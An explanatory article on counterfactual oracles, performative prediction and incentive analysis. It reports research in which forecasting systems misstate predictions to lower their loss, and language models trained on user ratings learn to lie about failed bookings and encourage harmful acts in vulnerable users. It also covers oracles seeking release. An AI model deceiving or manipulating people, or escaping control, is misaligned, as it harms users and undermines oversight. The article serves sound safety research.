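# Counterfactual oracles and the separation of planning from learning in AI agents

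## What an agent learns from and what it plans in

An oracle is an AI system whose only actions are answers to questions, and a counterfactual oracle chooses its answers as if nobody would ever read them. This design addresses the problem that announcing a prediction can change the event it concerns. If a widely trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Scoring a system on whether its predictions come true therefore rewards self-fulfilling predictions, whether or not its designers wanted them. A counterfactual oracle avoids this incentive because it picks the best answer for the case in which the answer stays hidden and so cannot influence the outcome.

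The idea extends from oracles to agents, which can do more than answer questions. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, distinguishes an agent's learning world from its planning world. The learning world is the world in which the agent acts and gathers the observations it learns from; for a deployed agent, that is the real world. The planning world is the model inside the agent in which it compares candidate actions and picks the best one. Designers of ordinary planning systems want the planning world to match the learning world as closely as possible, whereas designers of counterfactual oracles and related systems deliberately remove certain influences from the planning world.

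### Agents, rewards and world models

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a class of methods for sequential decision tasks (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In these tasks, an agent acts on an environment, the environment responds, and the agent acts again.

In a simple example, a program at a bakery decides every morning whether to bake a large or a small batch. The program is the agent, and the shop and its customers are the environment. The state is the situation the agent faces, here whether the shop is busy or quiet that day. The action is the size of the batch, and the reward is the day's profit. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "large when busy, small when quiet". An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, in this case three days.

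A small batch earns more that day because nothing is wasted, but a large batch brings back some customers who would otherwise find an empty shelf and stay away the next morning.

| Today | Batch | Profit today | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| busy | large | 8 | busy |
| busy | small | 10 | quiet |
| quiet | large | 2 | busy |
| quiet | small | 4 | quiet |

This table is a complete world model for the bakery. For every state and action it gives the reward and the state that follows. (A realistic model would give probabilities for the next state.)

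Agents usually maximise a sum of rewards over time, which reinforcement learning researchers call the return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent is myopic, meaning it considers only the immediate reward. A myopic bakery program that starts on a busy day bakes small batches throughout and earns 10 + 4 + 4 = 18.

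With $\gamma = 1$ the program has to take later rewards into account, which it can do by working backwards from the last day. On day three a small batch is best in either state, worth 10 if the shop is busy and 4 if it is quiet. On a busy day two, a large batch earns 8 and leads to a busy day three, for a total of 18, while a small batch gives only 10 + 4 = 14. On a quiet day two a large batch is again best, worth 2 + 10 = 12. So on day one a large batch is worth 8 + 18 = 26 and a small one 10 + 12 = 22. The best plan is a large batch on days one and two and a small batch on day three. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use "planning" for computations like this, which find the best policy when the agent already has the transition probabilities and rewards.

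The small batch on the last day drives customers away on day four, but day four lies outside the episode, so the agent does not count the loss. The designer's choice of where to end an episode therefore determines which consequences the agent has reason to consider.

### Learning with a model and without one

A real program would have to learn from experience instead of starting with the table, and it could do this in two broad ways.

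In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent first estimates the world model and then plans in it. For a small problem, the estimate can come from counting. If the program has baked a small batch on forty busy days, and thirty-six of the following days were quiet, it estimates the probability of a quiet day after that choice as 36/40, or 0.9. It then plans as though its estimates were correct. Chen and colleagues describe this as decoupling model estimation from the search for a policy. One advantage they point to is that an agent with a model can plan for a new task without gathering new data. However, this approach requires memory and computation, since the agent has to store and update a description of the whole environment.

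Model-free methods skip the world model. Q-learning, the best-known example, keeps one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step the agent moves that number a little, by a step size $\eta$, towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

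Here $r$ is the reward the agent received and $s'$ is the state it reached. Other model-free methods adjust the policy directly by raising the probability of actions that turned out well.

Learning methods also differ in whose behaviour the agent learns about. *Combining Off and On-Policy Training in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls learning on-policy when the policy that produces the behaviour is also the policy in training, and off-policy when the two differ. Murphy classes Q-learning as off-policy and the closely related Sarsa as on-policy, because their update rules use different actions. Suppose the bakery program bakes a small batch on a busy day two, earns 10, and then bakes a large batch on the quiet day three as an experiment. Q-learning adds the value of the best available action on day three, which is 4, and moves its estimate towards 14. Sarsa adds the value of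 the action the program took, which is 2, and moves its estimate towards 12. The agent's experiments and any other oddities in its behaviour therefore affect Sarsa's estimates directly, but Q-learning's at most indirectly.

Murphy lists model-based learning as off-policy too. If a small batch on a busy day led to a quiet day, the record of it is equally informative whether the program, the owner or a coin toss chose the batch.

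To separate planning from learning, a designer can copy a model-based agent's explicit world model and edit it before planning begins. A Q-table contains no separate world model to edit, because each entry already combines what happens next with how much reward it brings. Holtman's designs are all model-based for this reason, although he thinks suitable changes to a model-free system can sometimes achieve the same result.

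### A counterfactual in a game of dice

Editing a world model has an exact meaning in causal modelling, and Holtman introduces it with a simple game. A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. Call the green number $X$, the red number $Y$ and the total $T$. The causal model is a diagram with arrows from $X$ to $T$ and from $Y$ to $T$, plus one rule for each variable: $X$ and $Y$ each take the values 1 to 6 with probability 1/6, and $T = X + Y$. The arrows say how the overall probability breaks into factors:

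$$P(X, Y, T) = P(X)\,P(Y)\,P(T \mid X, Y)$$

The diagram can also serve as instructions for a simulator that fills in the green number, then the red number, and then adds them. On average, the total is 12 in one run out of 36.

One constructs a counterfactual by copying the diagram and changing part of the copy. Holtman replaces the red die with one that shows 6 on every side, so the rule for $Y$ becomes "always 6", and the rules for $X$ and $T$ stay the same. A total of 12 now has probability 1/6, and the average total rises from 7 to 9.5.

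A question can also compare the two worlds. Holtman puts the probability that the counterfactual total exceeds the factual one at 5/6. This is correct if the green die lands the same way in both worlds, because the counterfactual total is then higher whenever the ordinary red die shows something other than 6. If the green die were thrown separately in each world, the probability would be 20/27, or about 0.74. A complete counterfactual question must therefore specify what carries over from the actual world.

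An agent can plan with the all-sixes die without believing that real dice always land on six. Holtman distinguishes between using a model as a theory about a world and using it as a specification of how something should behave. Suppose that in a model of a dice game, the player writes down the total thrown, but a real player throws two ones and writes down 12. If the model is a theory, it is wrong, but if it is a specification, the player has made a mistake. The altered worlds in counterfactual planning are specifications of the calculation the agent should run, so evidence about real dice has no bearing on whether they are correct.

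### Two diagrams for one agent

Holtman writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems that match or exceed humans at general problem solving, but his way of describing an agent also applies to the bakery. He represents an agent with two causal influence diagrams, whereas earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues had represented the whole agent in one. A causal influence diagram is a graph of decisions, events and utilities whose arrows show what affects what.

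The diagram of the learning world shows states and actions following one another under the true dynamics $S$, where $S(s', s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It also shows a record of observations, $o$, to which the agent adds the new state, the old state and the action after every step, for instance "quiet, busy, small". A learning system $\mathcal{L}$ turns the record into a predictor, $L = \mathcal{L}(o)$, meant to approximate $S$.

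A perfect learner would reach $L = S$ after some time and stay there. Holtman considers this possible in toy worlds but generally impossible in complex ones, so he requires only a "reasonable" learner, for which $L \approx S$ always holds from some point on. The builder decides what counts as close enough for each application, for example by setting a minimum score on a benchmark that compares $L$ with $S$.

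The diagram of the planning world starts from the current state $s$, uses $L$ to generate later states, and attaches a reward function $R$ to each step. It defines $\pi_p^*$ as the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards in that world. The agent can build a new planning world at every time step. In practice it would find only an approximately optimal policy, since the exact calculation is usually intractable.

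The simplest agent in this scheme is the factual planner, whose planning world is meant to match reality. Its definition takes one line:

$$\pi(o, s) = \pi_p^*(s), \quad \text{where } L = \mathcal{L}(o)$$

Each morning, the bakery program turns its record into a predictor and uses it to plan the remaining days from that day's state. It then bakes the batch that came out best in planning and adds the result to the record. If its predictor were perfect from the start, the program would be the optimal agent described in reinforcement learning textbooks.

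The condition $L \approx S$ is harder to meet than it looks, because it covers every combination of state and action, including ones the agent has never tried. A predictor can therefore fit all past observations and still fail. Holtman makes this point with a predictor that ignores the action and merely looks up what happened before. Or suppose the bakery has baked only large batches on busy days and small ones on quiet days. The rule "tomorrow will be like today" fits the whole record, but it is wrong about a small batch on a busy day and a large one on a quiet day, and a planner has to compare these choices with the usual ones. Holtman expects a preference for simpler predictors to help, especially if the record contains some random actions. In the bakery, simplicity alone would not be enough, since the true rule ("large batches bring a busy day, small ones a quiet day") is just as short,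 but a few batches of random size would show which rule is right. Random actions carry risks, though, and Holtman lists unsafe exploration as one way his designs can fail.

Agents in realistic settings see only part of the world through their sensors. Their internal states may look nothing like real-world states, in which case comparing $L$ directly with $S$ makes no sense. Holtman instead compares sensor readings. The readings that the planning world projects for an action should be close to those that the real sensors would deliver after it.

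### Accuracy for the learner, reward for the planner

The condition $L \approx S$ does not involve reward, which is the central point of the two-diagram scheme. Holtman describes the standard approach as judging an agent and its learning system together, by how close the agent comes to the highest reward available. Any gap between what the agent knows and what it acts on then looks like a defect. Holtman instead judges the learning system by its accuracy alone and uses reward only to rank actions in the planning world. A designer can therefore keep the learning accurate while changing the world the agent plans in.

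Suppose, for example, that the bakery's designer keeps the learned predictor but cuts one arrow in the planning world, the one from today's batch to tomorrow's custom. In the altered world, custom stays the same from day to day. Starting on a busy day, the program bakes a small batch and plans for a profit of 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. The next day is quiet, as the learned predictor would have forecast. The program plans again from the quiet state, bakes another small batch, and ends up with 18. Its learning system has nothing to correct, because it made no error and doesn't measure lost profit.

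This is a foolish design for a bakery, because it loses the difference between 26 and 18. But the program no longer has any incentive to influence whether customers come back, and it would still plan ahead about anything else, such as flour deliveries. A designer may gladly accept a similar loss to remove an agent's incentive to influence the people who read its forecasts or supervise it.

Accuracy and reward are separate criteria, but in practice an agent's plans affect the data it learns from. Murphy notes that model-based systems usually alternate between learning and planning, so a half-trained policy determines which data to collect next. An agent that plans in an altered world will visit the states those plans lead to and have little data about others.

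### From 2012 to 2026

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how people might control and use a powerful AI system that only answers questions. In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle. Random erasure events occasionally hide this oracle's answer from its users, and it always gives the answer that would be best if the answer were hidden. Holtman's 2021 paper moved the erasure into the planning world and applied the same method to agents with stop buttons and replaceable goals. Designs from 2026 extend the separation to training, using predictors whose objective and updates do not depend on the effects of their own outputs on the world.

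## Finding out whether a system gains by changing what it is scored on

A counterfactual oracle takes extra work to build, and it answers a slightly different question from the one its users have in mind. A designer should therefore first check whether an ordinary oracle would score better by influencing events. For a single forecast, the designer can check this with some arithmetic. For a larger system, the designer can draw a causal diagram, then run experiments to see whether training produces the behaviour that the diagram shows is possible.

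### A forecast that moves a company's profit

Suppose an oracle publishes a forecast $x$ of a company's profit for the coming year, in millions of dollars. Lenders and customers read the forecast, and the higher it is, the more readily they deal with the company. The profit comes out as

$$y = 0.7c + 0.6x$$

where $c$ stands for the underlying strength of the business. Let $c$ be 6. If the oracle ignores its own influence and forecasts 6, the profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. Raising it to 7.8 doesn't fix the problem, because the profit then rises to 8.88. The forecast is right only if $x = 4.2 + 0.6x$, which gives 10.5. This is the only self-fulfilling forecast, or fixed point, in the example.

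An oracle can get to 10.5 without modelling its own influence. If it publishes each year's profit as the next year's forecast, and the business stays equally strong, its forecasts in successive years will be 6, 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, closing 40% of the remaining gap to 10.5 each time. With a multiplier of 1.2 instead of 0.6, the same rule would produce forecasts of 6, 11.4 and 17.88, and they would keep growing without limit.

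Some forecasting problems have no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid forecast. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. The example assumes that distancing always prevents many infections and that they always occur without it. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is accurate. The paper recovers a correct answer by asking for a forecast conditional on the distancing decision, which is many infections without distancing and few with it. This works as long as the forecast affects infections only through that decision.

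Other problems have several fixed points. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes describe a trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices go up, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices go down. Both predictions would be accurate, so the oracle cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. Its designers could ask it to pick the prediction that is better for humanity, but then they would have to give it the right goals, which is the difficulty they hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

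### Why predictable outcomes score better

So far the forecast has fixed the profit exactly. More realistically, the forecast $x$ leads to a range of possible profits with mean $f(x)$ and standard deviation $g(x)$. If the oracle's loss is the squared difference between forecast and profit, its expected loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-y)^2] = (x - f(x))^2 + g(x)^2$$

The first part is the squared bias, which is zero when the forecast equals the average profit it leads to. The second is the variance, which measures how unpredictable the profit is. Any oracle can reduce the bias, but only one whose forecasts influence the profit can also reduce the variance, by choosing forecasts that make the profit more predictable.

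Suppose that high forecasts attract speculators and make the company's profit more erratic, so that $g(x) = 0.2x$. The average profit is still $4.2 + 0.6x$.

| Forecast | Average profit | Squared bias | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 1.44 | 4.68 |
| 8.4 | 9.24 | 0.71 | 2.82 | 3.53 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 4.41 | 4.41 |

The forecast with the lowest expected loss is 8.4, even though publishing it leads to an average profit of 9.24. An oracle that minimises its loss would publish this figure despite calculating that it is too low, because the low figure keeps speculators away.

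The system can gain from even a very small departure from the honest forecast. Lowering the forecast from 10.5 to 10.4 adds 0.0016 to the squared bias but takes 0.084 off the variance. In general, a small misstatement increases the squared bias in proportion to its square, while it reduces the variance in proportion to the misstatement itself.

An oracle with more influence could score even better. If a forecast of zero profit made the lenders call in their loans and close the company, the profit would be exactly zero, and so would the oracle's prediction loss. Rubi and Johannes worry about the same thing on a much larger scale, since the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a hostile AI.

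Conditional forecasts do not remove the incentive. In an example adapted from Boeken and colleagues, a manager chooses between two projects, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. The manager asks an oracle for both probabilities and picks the project with the higher one. The manager then penalizes the oracle using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the oracle is honest, the manager picks the first project and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the oracle gives the first project a 20% chance and the second its true 25%, the manager picks the second and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The manager never discovers that the 20% figure is false, because nobody tries the first project.

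### Stable models and optimal models

Researchers call predictions performative when they change the outcomes they are about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two senses in which a performative model can be the best one. They write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when people act on its predictions, and $\ell$ for the loss. A model is performatively stable if, given the data it has brought about, no other model would fit them better:

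$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when one judges every model on the data that it would itself bring about:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

The formulas differ only in the distribution used to take the expectation. In the first, the data stay fixed during the search for the best $\theta$, while in the second they change with $\theta$, so the search accounts for the model's influence on the data. In the company example with speculators, the stable forecast is 10.5 and the optimal forecast is 8.4.

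Perdomo and his co-authors illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability $\frac12 + \theta X$. The true probability is $\frac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the effect of the feature and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the prediction's own influence. Under squared loss, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2 and $X$ is +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true probability is 77%, but its expected loss is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

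Whether a designer should want the stable model or the optimal one depends on what the predictions are for. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) develop methods for finding the optimal model, because stable models can have a much higher loss. This makes sense for an organisation that cares about the loss itself, but the same optimisation would teach an oracle to exaggerate, which is bad for users who want accurate information. The difference is sometimes small. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close under certain conditions on the loss and on how strongly the data react to the predictions. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes the stable model as a good approximation to the optimal one under certain assumptions.

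One weakness of stability is that an accurate prediction can still do harm. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, however the predictions influence them, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy after deployment is therefore weak evidence that an oracle has not influenced events.

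### What a better scoring rule can fix

A natural response is to look for a scoring rule that rewards honesty. When forecasts don't affect the outcome, any strictly proper scoring rule does this, because the forecaster's expected score is highest only when it reports its true beliefs. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that do affect the outcome. In its model, an expert reports probabilities $p$, and $f(p)$ is what the expert believes the probabilities are after making that report. The report is honest if $p = f(p)$.

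They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations in which only one report is honest and a different report scores higher. This happens even when the forecaster's influence is limited, so that a change in the report moves the true probabilities by less than the change itself. Such situations are also typical. If the function $f$ is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no honest report that leaves every outcome possible scores best. The reason is the same as in the company example, where lowering the forecast slightly reduced the score very little through bias and raised it more through lower variance.

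Their example of a bank run shows how bad the best-scoring report can be. The probability of a run depends on the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. Under the Brier score, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each carry an expected penalty of 0.09. A forecast that a run is certain pushes the true probability to 94.6% and has the lowest expected penalty available, 0.054. An oracle that minimised this penalty would therefore announce a certain run, even though a forecast of 10% would have kept the risk at 10%.

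For questions with only two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and his co-authors found scoring rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty, provided there is a known limit on the forecaster's influence. Under these rules, however, an error near one probability can matter vastly more than the same error near another. When several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, the rules still favour either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly chosen linear functions, the average straight-line distance between the best report and the true probabilities, each a list of five numbers, was 0.10. These are toy models, so we can infer little from them about the size of the error in any real application.

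Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and he constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in his two-outcome model with audits. Boeken and his co-authors prove an impossibility result for conditional forecasts and offer two ways around it. In one, the manager rewards the oracle according to how well the chosen project turns out. In the project example, the oracle's expected reward is then 0.5 if it is honest and 0.25 if it lies. But this gives the oracle a direct stake in the outcome, which is a drawback for safety.

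The other solution is to score only the bias. The manager estimates the variance from repeated outcomes and subtracts it from the penalty, so the oracle gains nothing by steering towards an easier question. In the company example, this moves the best forecast back from 8.4 to 10.5. This method needs at least two observed outcomes for each action taken, which rules out one-off decisions. The forecast also still influences the outcome, and an oracle with several fixed points could still announce any of them. Boeken and his co-authors also point to an existing proposal in which several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game.

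### Tracing paths in a diagram

The calculations above require numbers that a designer rarely has. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that needs only a causal influence diagram. In the diagram, $D$ is the system's decision and $U$ is its utility, which is whatever the system maximises. The diagram allows a control incentive on a variable $X$ if and only if there is a path that follows the arrows from $D$ through $X$ to $U$.

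In the company example, the decision is the forecast and the utility is the score. One arrow runs directly from the forecast to the score, since the score compares the forecast with the profit. Another route runs from the forecast through the profit to the score, so the oracle can have an incentive to control the profit. The strength of the business also affects the score, so the oracle would benefit from controlling it. But no arrow leads from the forecast to the strength of the business, so the oracle cannot control it, and the test correctly finds no control incentive.

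The formal definition behind the test uses a counterfactual. Imagine that the system makes its usual decision, but that $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. Everitt and his co-authors write the resulting utility as $U_{X_d}$. There is a control incentive on $X$, given the information $pa$ available to the system, if for some $d$ every optimal policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid pa]$$

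In other words, the system's influence on $X$ makes a difference to its expected utility, separately from everything else the decision does.

The main safety example is a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The system may therefore gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. To remove this incentive, the designers can reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but this no longer affects the reward. The system still has an incentive to get high predicted clicks, so it still recommends interesting posts. This solution depends on the preference model being right about the original user. If its training data already include the effects of earlier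 posts, its predictions will reflect the influence of those posts on the user's opinions.

The test has several limits:

- A path shows that an incentive is possible for some set of numbers that fits the diagram. It does not show that the actual system has the incentive, or how strong it is compared with others.
- The designer has to know the causal relationships. A missing arrow can hide exactly the influence that matters, and diagrams cope badly with relationships that change over time.
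- The theorem covers a single decision. For a system that acts repeatedly, one has to treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision or fix the later decisions in advance.
- A system can change a variable as a side effect without having any incentive to control it. If every good recommendation happens to make users angrier, removing anger from the objective won't keep them calm.

A control incentive also differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose by controlling a variable. The two share graphical criteria, so the diagram can rule out both, but it cannot show that a particular system acts with the intention.

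### When training brings out a hidden incentive

A system may never learn to use an influence that would improve its score. Rubi and Johannes point out that when an oracle is trained on historical records, those records contain no cases in which its own prediction affected the outcome. They therefore fit what the two call a consequence-aware oracle, which takes account of its predictions' consequences, just as well as a consequence-blind one, which ignores them. This means we cannot tell which kind we have from high accuracy on past data.

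Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of difference experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour it rewards, given enough capacity and training. They built two very simple tasks as unit tests to tell which learning methods reveal incentives to cause this shift.

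In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will not vary at the next step and will be trivial to predict. Doing this adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes later errors smaller. A learner that does it fails the test.

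The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step. Over time, though, constant defection earns −1/2 per step and constant cooperation earns 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the learner was supposed to be myopic and defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it shows the learner giving up reward now to improve its later situation.

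Ordinary gradient-based learners passed both tests. Krueger and his co-authors then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but the learners now often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. A learner that happened to cooperate collected the benefits at later steps, so it did well in the comparison and the outer loop copied it.

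Learners failed even when the outer loop compared them after every step. The researchers think this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so the comparison credits its current policy with a reward that its earlier action produced. They found support for this in Q-learning, which failed without any outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learner with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

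A proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners around among several copies of the environment, so that any later benefit from one learner's action goes to whichever learner comes next. It reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level of the ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and replacement at every step.

It did not work in a more complex simulation of news recommendation. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The effect appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, so a weak prototype might pass a test that a stronger version would fail. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, it shows what the outer loop adds but not how large the effect would be on a real platform.

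Designers should test the entire training process, including how the team selects models. A company that repeatedly deploys several versions and keeps the one with the best figures is running a kind of outer loop by hand, even if each version is myopic.

### Language models and user ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same problem in chatbots, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and other language models rated its replies as those users would. The researchers then trained the model on the replies with especially good or bad ratings. The roughly 128,000 starting prompts covered 28 kinds of situation in four groups: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices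 and political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use or violence. In the booking task, the tool always failed, but users could not see this and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned an error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user wanted to travel at all. Harmful behaviour increased similarly in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

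At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to this kind of influence and the rest rewarding sound advice. The model learned to tell them apart, encouraging harmful behaviour in the 2% and advising the others appropriately. It did so even when the prompts did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible. A designer who checked only average behaviour would see very little wrong.

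These conversations had only one or two turns, so the model did not need to plan far ahead. Making a system myopic can remove its incentive to change later episodes, but here the model could gain by influencing the user's opinion of the reply within the same episode. Runs of up to ten steps did not produce much more harmful behaviour, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

Safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

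Standard tests would have missed much of this. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without making the therapy conversations safer. The models' written reasoning was also unreliable, since it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

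All the users were simulated, and Williams and his co-authors concede that the ratings in the risky-advice task were unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. That seems plausible, but real ratings are likely to be sparser and noisier than simulated ones, so the experiment cannot show how quickly a deployed chatbot would learn to target such people. To detect targeted behaviour, they recommend inspecting the model's replies to prompts like those used in training, where it is most likely to appear. Outside evaluators usually lack those prompts, so in practice the developer has to do this check.

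## Building an oracle that answers as if nobody will read the answer

When an oracle can gain by influencing events, a better scoring rule removes that incentive only in special cases. Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 erasure design keeps an ordinary scoring rule but applies it only to answers that nobody has read.

In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) makes the pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it can affect the world only through its answers, and that some argument exists that would persuade its user, Alice, to release it. Once free, it could collect the highest possible reward. Nobody knows what such an argument would look like, so Armstrong replaces it with a secret key of unknown length. An eavesdropper, Eve, sees everything Alice sees, and the oracle gets the maximum reward if Eve learns the key. A safe design must give Alice useful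 answers without giving the oracle any reason to put the key in them.

### The procedure

1. Alice chooses a quantity $F$ whose value will become known later, such as a company's profit next year. She also names a source from which an automatic system can look up that value.
2. The oracle produces its answer $o$, which stays inside the sealed computer it runs on.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure event $E$ occurs. The probability is low, say 1%.
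4. If $E$ does not occur, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only then does Alice read the answer.
5. If $E$ occurs, nobody reads the answer. The automatic system stores it, waits for the value of $F$, gives the oracle the score $S(F, o)$ and ends the episode.

In step 4, the oracle has already received all the reward it will ever get for its answer by the time Alice reads it. An answer containing the key could still do damage, but the damage would earn the oracle no more reward.

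### Why the best answer ignores its readers

Let $I_E$ be 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it does not. The oracle's reward is then

$$R = I_E\,S(F, o)$$

To find the answer with the highest expected reward, split the expectation into the two cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid o] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E, o] \;+\; (1 - P(E)) \cdot 0$$

The second term covers the cases where Alice reads the answer, and it is zero whatever the answer is. In the first term, $P(E)$ is a fixed positive number, because the random draw does not depend on the answer. $P(E)$ therefore scales all the expected rewards equally and does not change which answer is best. So the oracle maximises its expected score in the erased case alone.

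In that case nobody has seen the answer, so it cannot have affected $F$:

$$\mathbb{E}[F \mid E, o] = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$$

The same holds for the whole distribution of $F$, including its variance. If the score is minus the squared error, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[-(F-o)^2 \mid E] = -\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) - (\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o)^2$$

In the earlier example with speculators, the oracle could score better by making the profit less variable. Here the variance is constant, and only the last term depends on the answer. That term is zero when $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer.

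Armstrong states the result for a whole family of proper scoring rules. For any strictly convex, differentiable function $g$, the rule is

$$S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F - o)\,g'(o)$$

With $g(o) = o^2$ this equals $F^2 - (F-o)^2$, which is the squared-error score plus $F^2$. The extra term makes no difference after an erasure, because the oracle cannot influence $F$. If people read the answer, $F^2$ could depend on it, and different answers might score best under the two rules.

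If the company from the previous section earns a profit equal to its underlying strength of 6 when nobody reads the forecast, a counterfactual oracle forecasts 6. After an erasure, the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5 would have a squared error of 20.25. A forecast of zero, which would close the company if published, would have a squared error of 36.

The design also gives a definite answer to questions that have no self-fulfilling forecast or more than one. In the Covid example, if policy makers would not impose distancing without a forecast, there are many infections when the forecast is erased, so the oracle predicts many. In the stock market example, there is only one expected price when nobody hears a prediction.

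### What has to hold for the derivation to work

The answer must not leak after an erasure. If a technician can look it up in a log, or a trading program can read it from the same machine, the oracle can again affect $F$. The random draw must also be unpredictable. If the oracle could tell in advance that Alice would read its answer, it would get zero reward for any answer and have no reason to be accurate.

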